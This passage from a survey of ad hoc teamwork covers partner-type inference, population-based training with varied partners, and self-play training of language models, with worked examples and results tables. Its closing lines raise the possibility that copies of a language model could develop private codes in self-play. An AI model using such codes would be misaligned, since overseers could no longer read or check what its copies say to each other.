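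Chirra and colleagues reply that people also draw on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they meet strangers. They accept that shared training may help, and say their study cannot separate its contribution. They did test whether the models had memorised solutions. When asked about OvercookedV2, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts or describe the coordination problem in them, while Claude Fable 5.1 named all six. If memory explained the results, Fable should have had a large advantage, but the two models' scores were similar. However, a model may use something that it cannot recite when asked.

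They also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. Programs from separate runs of Astra scored 66 and 77 when paired in these kitchens. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did at least as well in self-play, with 90 and 80, but scored only 31 and 36 when paired with agents from other runs. Because the kitchens were new, the language models cannot have memorised solutions to them, but they could still share general habits about how to run a kitchen.

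Another experiment addresses the objection more directly. Chirra and colleagues asked the same models for programs that would score as highly as possible in self-play, without mentioning strangers. The stronger models' programs then had higher self-play scores and a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The models' shared training was the same in both cases, so it does not make programs compatible unless the models also aim for compatibility. They may still use what they share to judge which choices are safe to aim for.

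Whether shared training counts as cheating depends on which partners an agent will meet. If they are mostly language models trained on similar text, they will share that background in use as well as in the test, and an agent may as well rely on it. Shared training is a problem if developers assume the scores also apply to other kinds of partners. Without written conventions, for example, Fable's programs scored 19.50 with programs from other Fable runs and 14.87 with a bot written by human players.

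## Working out what kind of partner one has

An agent usually has to infer its partner's conventions from how the partner plays. Ad hoc teamwork researchers have mostly approached this by giving the agent a list of the kinds of partner it might meet. The agent observes its partner, identifies which kind it resembles, and plays a best response to that kind.

### From playbooks to types

In robot soccer, a *play* is a plan for a whole team, and a *playbook* is a collection of plays. *Plays as Effective Multiagent Plans* describes how the CMDragons team used a playbook. *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (Bowling and McCracken, 2005) considers a single robot that joins a team it knows nothing about. According to *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015), this newcomer has a different playbook from its partners. It predicts which roles they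 will take and rates each of its own plays over a large number of games. This rating is slow, and a robot in a pick-up match may get only one game.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), learns from every move. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) builds it from two older ideas: John Harsanyi's analysis of games whose players don't know one another's types, and Richard Bellman's equation, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow. A *type* here is a complete policy. For any history of play, it gives the probability of each move the partner might make. The method works as follows:

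1. The designer lists some types and gives each a starting probability, such as equal shares.
2. After each move by the partner, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the probability which that type gave to the move. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. For each of its own possible actions, the agent works out the expected payoff with every type, looking some way ahead, and weights these payoffs by the types' probabilities.
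4. It takes the action with the highest weighted payoff.

*E-HBA* (2019) writes the second step as a formula. In simpler notation, it is:

P(type | moves so far) = *c* × P(type) × P(move 1 | type) × P(move 2 | type) × …

Here *c* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a soccer partner is equally likely to be a chaser, which goes to the ball with probability 0.8, or a supporter, which does so with probability 0.3. The probability that the partner is a chaser and goes to the ball is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability that it is a supporter and goes to the ball is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the agent sees it go to the ball, the probability that it is a chaser is therefore 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or 0.73. If it goes to the ball again, multiplying by 0.8 and 0.3 once more gives 0.32 and 0.045, and the probability that it is a chaser rises to 0.88. The agent should now expect the partner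 to go to the ball next time with probability 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74, so the agent will probably do better to move into space for a pass.

The remaining 12% still matters in the third step. The penalty for a collapse in Brittle Bridge is 1,000 points, so a plan that would bring down the bridge with a partner type that has a probability of 0.12 loses 120 points on average. An agent that treated the most probable type as certain would overlook this loss.

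### When the right type is missing

The designer writes the list, so the real partner's type may not be on it. Suppose the partner goes to the ball half the time. After 20 moves, 10 of them to the ball, the agent wrongly assigns a 94% probability to the supporter type. After 40 evenly split moves, that probability rises to 99.6%. The update only compares the listed types with each other, so the agent can become nearly certain of one even when they all fit badly.

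A type that is nearly right can also disappear. If a type says that the partner always goes to the ball, one exception multiplies its probability by zero, and no later evidence can bring it back. Meanwhile a useless type that predicts every move at random survives. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, therefore use a gentler update, the polynomial weights algorithm:

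new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the probability of the partner's move under that type, and η, which is at most 0.5, sets how fast the agent learns. With η at 0.5, a type under which the move was impossible loses half its weight instead of all of it. In the soccer example, two moves to the ball raise the chaser's probability to 0.66 instead of 0.88. With the partner that isn't on the list, 20 evenly split moves leave the agent 56% sure of the supporter instead of 94%. The agent takes longer to identify a partner that is on the list, but its mistake is smaller when the partner isn't. Barrett and colleagues preferred this update after informal tests but give no figures for the comparison.

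### Joining teams that students wrote

Barrett and colleagues built the PLASTIC algorithm around this update. The list can be written by hand or learned from experience. They tested PLASTIC in a pursuit game on a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite edges connect. Four hunters try to surround a randomly moving prey, and each can move one square per step. The agent replaced one hunter. The score was the number of captures in 500 steps, averaged over 1,000 trials.

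The partners were teams of hunters that students had written for a university course assignment, which did not mention ad hoc teamwork. Barrett and colleagues used 29 of the 31 teams. In the first test with these teams, the agent had only four types, all written by hand and none a model of any student's program. One type headed greedily for the nearest free square beside the prey, one made way for its partners, and two moved partly at random.

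The agent's teams averaged 13.36 captures, about a third more than the 9.97 they averaged when the student's own hunter filled the same place, even though all four of the agent's models were wrong. Barrett and colleagues call this surprising. It is a good argument against simply copying one's partners, since a copy would have the same weaknesses.

The result is weaker evidence that the agent worked out what its partners were like, because the agent also planned ahead by simulating many possible futures, and planning alone helped a great deal. In an earlier test, the agent knew exactly which hand-written hunters it was playing with, so it had nothing to infer. Planning still raised the number of captures from 6.12 to 15.07 with one type and from 2.60 to 14.47 with another, again compared with copying the partners. Barrett and colleagues did not test a planner that treated its four partner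 types as equally likely throughout. That comparison would have shown what the inference added.

The agent could also learn its own list. It watched 28 of the student teams for 50,000 steps each, then joined the 29th. It again beat the student's hunter, though it did even better if it had also watched the 29th team beforehand. When the agent combined its records of old partners with observations of the new ones, 10 steps of observation were enough for a useful model, and 100 steps were not significantly better.

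### Recognising seven soccer teams

Simulated soccer is too complicated for this kind of planning, so Barrett and Stone used a second version of PLASTIC that chooses between ready-made policies. Their agent joined attackers who were trying to score in one half of the pitch. The attackers came from one of six teams in the 2013 RoboCup competition or from the standard agent2d team. The agent had learned a separate policy for each team by practising 100,000 attacks with it.

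In the test, nobody told the agent which team it had joined. After every action, it found the most similar situation in its records of each team and compared what followed there with what had just happened on the pitch. It updated its beliefs using the gentler rule, with η at 0.1, and followed the policy for the most probable team. It was soon scoring about as often as an agent that knew the team from the start. A rival method, which tried out whole policies and counted goals, improved much more slowly because it got only one result per attack, and a single goal or miss is weak evidence about a policy.

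All seven teams were on the agent's list, so the test measured how well it recognised familiar partners, not how well it cooperated with strangers. In the smaller game, with two attackers against two defenders, adding the agent helped more than choosing the right policy did. One attacker alone scored 19% of the time. With the agent added, the pair scored roughly 34% to 44% of the time, and that range includes an agent that picked one of its seven policies at random. In the larger game, with four attackers against five defenders, the attackers scored 29% of the time without the agent and roughly 30% to 38% with it, so most of the improvement the agent could make depended on choosing the right policy.

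### Partners that learn

Barrett and colleagues assume that partners react to the agent but do not learn from it. When partners do learn, the agent's actions also affect how those partners behave later, so an action with a lower immediate reward can be the better choice. In 2010 Stone and Kraus worked out when this is the case for the teacher and learner with the three-armed slot machine.

The learner cannot pull the best arm, so it pulls whichever of the other two has the higher average payoff so far, counting the teacher's pulls as well as its own. Stone and colleagues assume that the teacher knows this rule and the number of rounds left. Suppose the best arm always pays 10, the middle arm pays 18 or 0 with equal chance, which averages 9, and the worst arm always pays 5. The learner has seen the middle arm once, when it paid 0, and the worst arm once. Left alone, it will pull the worst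 arm for the rest of the game and never find out that the middle arm pays more on average.

With one round left, the teacher pulls first and the learner second:

| Teacher's choice | Teacher's expected payoff | Learner's expected payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Middle arm | 9 | 7 | 16 |

If the middle arm yields 18 points, its average rises to 9 and the learner switches to it, for an expected 9 points. If it yields 0 again, the learner stays with the worst arm and gets 5. The learner's expected score is therefore 7, so the teacher has given up 1 point to raise the learner's score by 2. With more rounds left, the learner can benefit from the switch several times. But if the learner already preferred the middle arm, the teacher would have little to teach in this last round and should take its 10 points.

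Stone and Kraus proved which arms a teacher needs to consider, and found an efficient way to compute the best arm when payoffs are discrete. Stone and colleagues gave a soccer version of the problem, in which a midfielder who can pass to any of three forwards plays beside a new midfielder who can pass to only two of them. The new midfielder learns how good the forwards are by watching.

*Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) also covers games in which both players choose at once. Suppose matching on the left lever scores 1 point, matching on the right scores 2, and the partner always pulls the lever the agent pulled last time. If both are pulling the left lever, the agent can switch to the right, score 0 once, and score 2 points a round from then on. An agent that considered only the next round's score would never switch.

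Both calculations require knowing how the partner learns. HBA can partly relax that requirement because a type's probabilities can depend on the whole history of play. A designer can therefore list several learning rules as types and let the agent find out which one fits.

### Teams of changing size

Lists of types become unwieldy as teams grow. Three partners who could each be any of four types make 64 possible groups. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types in Multiagent Systems* (2019) has the agent keep a separate belief about each partner and multiply these to get a belief about the whole group. The soccer version of PLASTIC learns a policy for each complete team, so it would need a new one for every mixture of partners.

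More recent methods replace the handwritten list with a neural network. Mirsky and colleagues describe how the network turns observations of a partner into an *embedding*, a short string of numbers that represents the partner's type. Graph-based policy learning (GPL) extends this to *open* teams, whose members come and go. It treats each agent as a point and each pair of agents as a link, and applies the same learned functions to every point and every link, so adding a partner doesn't require a new network.

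In *N-agent ad hoc teamwork*, the designer controls several agents that work with several strangers. For example, a warehouse might own three robots and hire four from another firm. The three can rely on conventions they learned together, but they can't assume the hired robots know those conventions. The setting reduces to the original ad hoc problem when the designer controls only one agent, and to ordinary team training when there are no strangers.

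### What a partner is able to do

A type describes how a partner behaves in one task, so what the agent has learned about the partner may be useless in the next. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) instead estimate what a partner can do. A partner who cannot lift plates while cooking cannot lift them while clearing up either.

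One agent represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities. After each shared task, it draws 500 possible lists and works out the plan a team would follow under each. It keeps the lists whose plans come close to what happened, and assumes the partner has any ability that appears in more than half of those lists.

This worked well in a simulated household with 20 abilities. After five tasks, the agent's list was almost entirely right. At first, the simulated human partner had to correct about 75% of the agent's actions. That fell below 30% with a partner who could do nearly everything, and below 5% with one who could handle objects in only two rooms. The second partner is probably easier to plan with because there are fewer ways to divide the work.

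In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the agent still got about 80% of the list right, but with two of the three kinds of partner it needed almost as many corrections as before. It gave partners far fewer jobs they could not do, but there were many equally good ways to make the dish, and the agent could not tell from the list of abilities which one the partner had in mind.

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 15 games each. People rarely followed the single plan the method predicted, so the method rejected nearly all of its candidate lists and got 46% to 75% of the abilities wrong. A second version compares the recording with up to 50 varied plans for each list. It reduced the error rate to 29%, 39% and 27% for the three kinds of partner.

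That is a large improvement, but over a very poor result. By their descriptions, the first and third kinds of partner lacked three of the ten abilities, so an agent that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong about only 30%. With real people, the better method hardly beat that assumption for those two kinds. It also worked only from recordings, so nobody knows whether its estimates would have helped people cook.

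### Right about the partner, wrong about what to do

In that kitchen, the agent's belief was mostly correct but not enough to determine what it should do. An agent can also have a belief that is enough to determine what it should do, and still fail to act on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *belief–action gap* and measures it in language-model agents.

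Their agents play a more elaborate version of Overcooked. The language model picks a skill, such as washing plates, and ordinary code carries out the individual steps. If the agent's partner starts washing the plates while the agent is on its way to do so, the agent may notice, but it carries on to the sink unless something interrupts it.

Goel and colleagues' system, BayesBeliefAgent, adds a small program that makes inferences about the partner without using the language model. Like HBA, it updates a probability for each skill the partner might be using. Since it has no access to the partner's code, it assumes that the partner would carry out a skill as the agent would. Before each update, it checks the partner's new move against its current best guess. If that guess was stable and confident but made the move very unlikely, the program stops the agent's current skill and has the language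 model choose again. This check can catch a bad fit that an ordinary update would hide, but the program can still only choose from a fixed, handwritten list of skills.

The table compares it with ProAgent, an earlier language-model planner that does not revise its beliefs in this way. The gap is the share of decisions where the agent was right about the partner's skill but chose or continued with a skill of its own that did not complement it.

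| Kitchen layout | Agent | Right about partner's skill | Belief–action gap | Both doing the same job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 79% | 20% | 15% |
| Open | ProAgent | 78% | 41% | 30% |
| Ring | BayesBeliefAgent | 71% | 28% | 23% |
| Ring | ProAgent | 71% | 38% | 30% |
| Forced Coordination | BayesBeliefAgent | 61% | 42% | 37% |
| Forced Coordination | ProAgent | 60% | 47% | 41% |

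The two agents understood their partners equally well, but in the open kitchen one of them wasted that understanding twice as often.

Adding the belief to the language model's prompt did not help much. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, agents averaged 1,080 points with neither the belief nor the interruptions, 1,190 with the belief alone, 1,405 with interruptions alone, and 1,533 with both. Scores varied by more than 400 points between games, so the gain from the belief alone could easily be chance. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the ranking of the four versions changed from one group of partners to the next.

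The gap may have less to do with how language models reason than with how seldom they are asked to choose. When Goel and colleagues had the model choose again every ten steps, it scored 1,490 in the same setting, close to BayesBeliefAgent's 1,533. It needed 43 extra decisions per game, while BayesBeliefAgent needed 2, so the partner model mainly saved expensive calls to the language model. A text agent that chooses every move separately would not have the problem of choosing too seldom, although it can still misuse what it knows. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, both old by late 2026, and GPT-5.2 did no better overall.

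### When a partner model is worth having

Identifying the partner is useful only if different partners call for different actions. Suppose a partner always pulls the left lever or always pulls the right, and matching it scores 1 point. A third lever scores 0.9 whatever the partner does. In a single round, the agent should pull this safe lever, because guessing averages 0.5. Over ten rounds, it can pull the safe lever once, see what the partner pulls, and match it from then on, scoring 9.9 points instead of 9. If it could learn the partner's habit only by trying to match it, it would average 9.5. In a game of fewer than five rounds, it would then do better to pull the safe lever every time.

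The soccer results fit this pattern. Barrett and Stone also trained one policy on the combined records of all seven teams. In the larger game, the agent that identified its partners did significantly better than this policy only after the third attack. In the driving study, programs from separate training runs already reached their destinations as often with each other as with their own copies, so a partner model could add almost no improvement.

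Goel and colleagues' kitchens provide a more recent comparison, between two agents trained by reinforcement learning. TALENTS estimates which of several learned strategies its partner is using and responds to that one, while GAMMA learns a single policy from practice with many generated partners. TALENTS clearly outscored GAMMA in three of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, by 935 points to 649, 1,237 to 864 and 1,101 to 692. In the other six, the two were close given how much scores varied. The agents differ in more than partner modelling, so TALENTS's lead cannot be attributed to partner modelling alone. The better of the two, which had trained in the game itself, also beat BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine settings.

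How well an agent can work out what kind of partner it has also depends on how long they work together. An assistant that exchanges three messages with a stranger's assistant to set a date sees hardly any behaviour to learn from, so it will usually have to rely on a policy that works with most partners. A coding agent that shares a project with the same partner for a week has time to learn what that partner is like, provided that something makes it reconsider when the partner's behaviour changes.

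## Training with varied partners

To produce a policy that works with most partners, researchers usually have the agent practise with many different ones before it meets a stranger.

### A population and a best response

This training has two stages. The designer first builds a partner population of *K* policies, π₁ to π_K, and freezes them. The designer then trains the agent's policy π to get the highest average score across the population:

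maximise [*J*(π, π₁) + *J*(π, π₂) + … + *J*(π, π_K)] ÷ *K*

As before, *J* is the expected score of a pair.

Suppose the two-lever game lasts ten rounds and each partner in the population always pulls one lever. If one partner pulls left and another pulls right, the agent learns to try a lever and then match its partner. But if both pull left, the agent learns only to pull left. It may then score 0 with a stranger who pulls right, because the second stage can't make up for partners missing from the first.

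*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) introduced the best-known version, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). Strouse and colleagues trained several agents by ordinary self-play with different seeds, then filled the population with the finished agents and checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training. When Kang and colleagues used FCP for comparison, they saved each of ten runs at three points, which gave them 30 partners.

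Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and those saved at different checkpoints differ in skill. A half-trained cook may carry onions but never fetch a plate. An agent that has trained only with experts may wait beside a full pot for its partner to bring one, while an agent that has trained with beginners learns to fetch the plate itself. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of adjustment in an agent trained with a similar mix of partners. When the agent was carrying an onion and its partner was skilled, it used the nearest pot and left the partner to fill the other one. With a beginner, it took the onion to the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

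FCP mattered in 2021 because the alternative was to collect human data. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) had found that Overcooked agents trained without such data did very well with agents like themselves but drastically worse with a model of a human player. It proposed training agents with models that imitated people, which required recordings of people playing. Strouse and colleagues' agents needed no human data, and with human partners they scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a group that learned together, or with models that imitated people. The human partners also strongly preferred them. FCP has since become a standard baseline, and newer methods have beaten it in trials with people.

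### Seeds that repeat one another

Self-play agents trained from different random seeds often learn the same strategy. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents score only if they meet at the same one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five populations of four self-play agents each. On average, a population covered 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one population all four agents settled on the same landmark.

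Teiletche and colleagues call this mode collapse, but four agents that each picked a landmark at random would cover about the same number, 2.7 on average. The shortfall gets worse as the number of conventions grows. Kang and colleagues' grid game has 24 equally good conventions, and ten runs that each settled on one at random would together cover only about eight. In that game, FCP with ten runs scored 236 in cross-play, which is better than the 77 from plain self-play but far below the 987 that FCP agents scored with their own copies.

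More seeds would eventually fill those gaps, but they don't help when every run avoids a behaviour for the same reason. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup. Every self-play run learns to make onion soup, so every partner in an FCP population does too, including the partly trained checkpoints. A person who dislikes onions may fetch only tomatoes, and the FCP agent then ruins the tomato soup.

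### What has to differ

Designers can also reward partners directly for being different from one another, but they have to choose what "different" means. The simplest choice is to look at actions. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) averages the partners' policies and adds a bonus for the entropy of that average. As Teiletche and colleagues set out, the bonus has two parts:

entropy of the average policy = average entropy of the partners + disagreement between the partners

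Suppose two partners each toss a coin to choose between the left and right levers. Their average policy is half left and half right. If one partner always pulls left and the other always pulls right, the average policy is the same, and so is the bonus. Yet the agent must now respond in opposite ways to the two partners, whereas the coin-tossers gave it nothing to adapt to. The second pair does earn more reward from the game itself, because a coin-tosser matches its copy only half the time.

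If variety is measured only by how much partners disagree in their actions, a population can look varied even when the agent should respond to every partner in the same way. In a large kitchen, for example, two cooks may carry onions around opposite sides of a counter. They disagree at almost every step, but the agent should fetch plates and serve with either one.

An average can also hide near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement between partners in populations of eight, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. MEP's population averaged 0.336 across five kitchens, more than FCP's 0.309. But in one kitchen, its two most similar partners differed by only 0.005, so the agent practised with nearly the same partner twice.

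*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) presents GAMMA, a method that fits a generative model to recorded play and draws new partners from it. The recordings can come from simulated agents, with a small amount of human data added to make the partners more like people. The model generates partners whose behaviour falls between that of the recorded ones, but it still depends on what the recordings contain.

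### Partners that sabotage

Pairing two partners with each other is a more direct test of whether they need different responses. If a left-puller and a right-puller score 0 together, no single fixed policy can suit both. Several methods therefore build populations by rewarding each new partner for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with those already in the population.

But a partner can also score badly on purpose. It might begin each game with a pointless move, such as turning round twice, and cook only if the other player does the same. Otherwise it blocks the stove. This partner scores perfectly with a copy of itself and 0 with everyone else, so the method rates it highly as a new convention. An agent that trains with it learns only to make the opening move.

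*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced a method called CoMeDi to prevent this. In simplified notation, each new partner π maximises:

*J*(π, π) − 0.25 × *J*(π, nearest earlier partner) + *J*(mixed play)

The weights are the ones Teiletche and colleagues used, following the original program. The nearest earlier partner is the one with which the new partner scores highest. In mixed play, the new partner starts a game with that earlier partner. At a random moment, the new partner takes over both roles, and only the points scored after that count. If it has blocked the stove because the other player didn't know the password, it then has to deal with the blocked stove itself. It therefore does better if it keeps the kitchen in working order with any partner and differs from earlier partners only in how it works.

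An Overcooked trial with people compared CoMeDi with a version that only minimised the score between partners. People playing with an expert human averaged 3.25. Only CoMeDi, which includes mixed play, scored higher, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

*ROTATE* (2025) instead chooses partners according to what the agent in training is bad at. It uses *regret*, which is the score that the agent is missing with a given partner:

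regret = *J*(best response to the partner, partner) − *J*(agent, partner)

If the agent always pulls left, its regret with a partner that pulls right is 1 in a single round, because a best response would score 1 and the agent scores 0. Its regret is zero with a partner nobody could score with. Regret is therefore a better target for generating partners than a low score, which would reward making partners useless. Earlier methods measured regret between the partners themselves, fixed the population before training the agent, and measured regret only from the start of the game. *ROTATE* keeps producing partners as the agent improves.

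The last difference matters for sabotage, because measuring regret in the middle of games can separate saboteurs from partners who are merely unfamiliar. Suppose a partner stands in front of the stove unless the agent gives a password. Regret is high at the start of the game, because a best response would know the password. Once the agent has failed to give it, regret is low, because even a best response taking over from that point would find the stove blocked.

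### Changing the kitchen

Researchers can also vary the environment instead of the partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses self-play, training a single agent with its own copy across many generated Overcooked kitchens. It reports that this agent works with new partners, including people, in kitchens it has never seen, and says this challenges the common view that self-play is not enough. An agent that meets a new kitchen in every game can't memorise a route, so it has to learn general habits, such as keeping out of the way and doing whatever job is still undone.

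This fits the earlier finding from *OvercookedV2* that most failures in the original game came from unfamiliar situations. It also suggests the method should fail wherever two conventions are equally good in every environment. Zhang and colleagues tested such a case, in which two agents on a grid had to reach the same one of two goals, and the goals' positions changed from game to game. Agents trained by cross-environment self-play handled new goal positions well, but their scores dropped when they met agents from other runs, because no arrangement of the goals had led separate runs to the same way of choosing between them.

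Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains partners by self-play across many environments, then trains the final agent with those partners and their checkpoints, also across many environments. The agent must also predict what the game will look like one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In the two-goal game, CECP agents scored about twice as much as agents trained with cross-environment self-play when both the goal positions and the partner were new.

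Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. People scored significantly more with CECP than with any other agent, including FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, though most of the other agents had. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the scores with agents from other runs, so varied partners don't explain all of the improvement. By the researchers' own measure, CECP's partners were also no more varied than FCP's (0.299 against 0.309).

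### Blocking a state

Kang and colleagues get some of the benefit of new environments without building any. Their partners play in the ordinary kitchen but lose points for going near a chosen state, such as standing in a particular doorway. The partner's reward becomes:

ordinary reward − α ÷ (distance from the blocked state + a small constant)

Here α sets the size of the penalty. A cook who has to avoid the doorway finds the next best way to work, perhaps by going round the other side or passing plates over the counter. Penalising a different state produces a different cook. The agent in training is not penalised and doesn't know which state its partner is avoiding. It practises with these partners half the time and with a copy of itself the other half.

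Blocking some states makes a partner useless, for example if it can't go near the plates. The method therefore estimates how much each block would lower the expected score and picks the more harmful blocks less often. By the end of training, it picks a state with probability proportional to e^(−loss), where loss is the estimated drop in score, so a block that lowers the score by 3 comes up about 5% as often as a harmless one.

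The table gives self-play scores followed by inter-seed cross-play scores in four Overcooked kitchens.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| FCP | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
| MEP | 87 / 83 | 142 / 143 | 203 / 205 | 38 / 43 |
| GAMMA | 66 / 74 | 143 / 142 | 181 / 182 | 108 / 129 |
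| Cross-environment self-play | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

FCP and MEP almost close the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but partly because their self-play scores are lower. State blocking leaves a gap of 78 points in Counter Circuit but still has by far the best cross-play score there. The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, and they list only five procedural environments for cross-environment self-play, which depends on having many.

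Their tests of the separate parts are more informative because they all use the same program. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copy of the agent, so the agent needed both kinds of partner. Choosing the blocked states at random lowered the score to 119.

In a trial with 40 people, state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens tested. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated it best for coordination.

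### Partners described in words

A person would describe two cooks by their jobs, such as "only fetches onions" or "waits for the soup and serves it", and would hardly mention their routes. Teiletche and colleagues' system, PopGen, uses a language model to create partners at this level. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the game and proposes many ways to play it. It then selects the most realistic and specific ones.
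2. It writes a program for each chosen behaviour.
3. A second model watches the program play and judges whether it behaves as described.
4. If it doesn't, an adviser model explains what went wrong, and the first model rewrites the program.
5. The final agent trains with the finished programs, meeting the difficult ones more often. With four partners, it plays the hardest one 40% of the time and the easiest 10%.

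Teiletche and colleagues tested the agents with four held-out partners in each of four games. The partners were programs that people had specified in advance.

| Training population | Landmark meeting | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play seeds | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63 |
| FCP | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 41 |
| MEP | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 34 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86 |
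| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 121 |

PopGen's lead is clear in foraging and hunting. In the other two games, scores varied so much between runs that its lead over CoMeDi could be due to chance. FCP only adds checkpoints to the self-play seeds, and this made no clear difference in any of the four games.

The Overcooked results are also partly due to weak baselines. Agents earned points for early steps such as filling a pot, and the self-play agents spent about 80% of their recorded actions fetching onions and putting them in pots. They served almost no soup. Agents trained with these partners never learned to fetch onions themselves, so they scored 0 with held-out partners who only plated and served. This shows clearly that agents can fail to learn a skill when none of their training partners require it. However, longer training would probably have produced better partners, as it did for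 Kang and colleagues. The held-out partners also each did a single job, which is the kind of behaviour a language model tends to describe. No people took part, and Teiletche and colleagues say that a human trial is still necessary.

In Overcooked, training with a few well-chosen partners gave most of the benefit. Every agent trained with only one or two distinct partners failed completely with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. Average scores improved by 34% when the population grew from three partners to four, and hardly at all after that. The number needed surely depends on the game, since the Overcooked kitchen has only a few jobs to divide.

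### Training language models together

Most research on training language models to interact uses self-play, often without testing the result with an unfamiliar partner. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with one model playing both sides of Tic-Tac-Toe, a simplified poker and a small version of Hanabi. They then tested it on a harder game related to each one. When they repeated the training with the larger Qwen3-8B, its score in the harder Hanabi rose from 4.55 to 37.27 out of a possible 100.

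These tests used new games, but the Hanabi scores came from self-play, so both players shared the conventions they had learned. In the other games, the agents faced unfamiliar opponents, such as search programs. Those games are purely competitive, so a strong policy doesn't need to share conventions with its opponent, and winning is little evidence that an agent can cooperate.

Yuan and colleagues also put the trained models into two existing systems where several agents answer questions together, by debating in one and collaborating in the other. The average score on mathematics and science tests rose by about 3 points in each system. The largest gain was 10 points on AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, which is three more correct answers. In the debates, the agents ignored each other's messages less often and stayed on topic better. Of the study's experiments, this one comes closest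 to testing cooperation in a new setting, but the researchers varied the task and the trained model without varying the partner.

In one comparison that does concern partners, they trained some models against a single expert opponent that never changed. The Tic-Tac-Toe model got better at Tic-Tac-Toe than its self-play counterpart, but worse at both versions of Hanabi. The poker model did worse at poker and scored 0 in all five other games, probably because it had stopped producing sensible moves at all. Even so, the result is a warning against training a language model with a population of one fixed opponent.

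In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied self-play to conversation. One model plays every participant, for example a buyer and a seller with opposing price limits, and GPT-5 scores each of them at the end. After training, the model talked to the untrained model it had started from. It scored higher than the untrained model on goals and relationships, and its lead was larger on skills that the training had not directly rewarded, such as seeking compromise. In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and voting, the trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. The partner in these tests came from outside the training, but it was an earlier version of the same model.

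In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) wanted a model that accepts good suggestions from a partner and resists bad ones. In one task, the group sees four cards marked U, S, 8 and 9 and has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are U and 9. A partner may suggest 8, which sounds relevant but can't disprove the rule.

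They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to maximise:

task reward − λ₁ × (difference from a reference model) − λ₂ × (difference from its own answer when told to disregard the suggestion)

The last term compares the model's answer with the one it gives when the same conversation includes a statement that the suggestion will definitely not help. The penalty is small if the two answers are much the same, because the model then has its own reasons for its answer. If the penalty's weight, λ₂, is too high, the model ignores good advice as well. The best value found was 0.2. The trained model scored 0.88 on the card task, against 0.82 for the best of the other methods, and 14.06 against 9.56 on a block-weighing task.

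Nath and Krishnaswamy's main tests used only one partner, GPT-4o with a fixed prompt. The training data also came from conversations in which GPT-4o played both roles. They leave other partners, including people, to future work. Their results show that a model can learn to handle GPT-4o's suggestions better, but not whether it would do the same with a partner that makes different mistakes.

### Could copies of a language model develop private conventions?

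Agents that communicate in language could develop their own codes in self-play, as other agents can, because the reward strengthens whatever code works between copies. Language also offers far more possible signals than a light or a coloured card.

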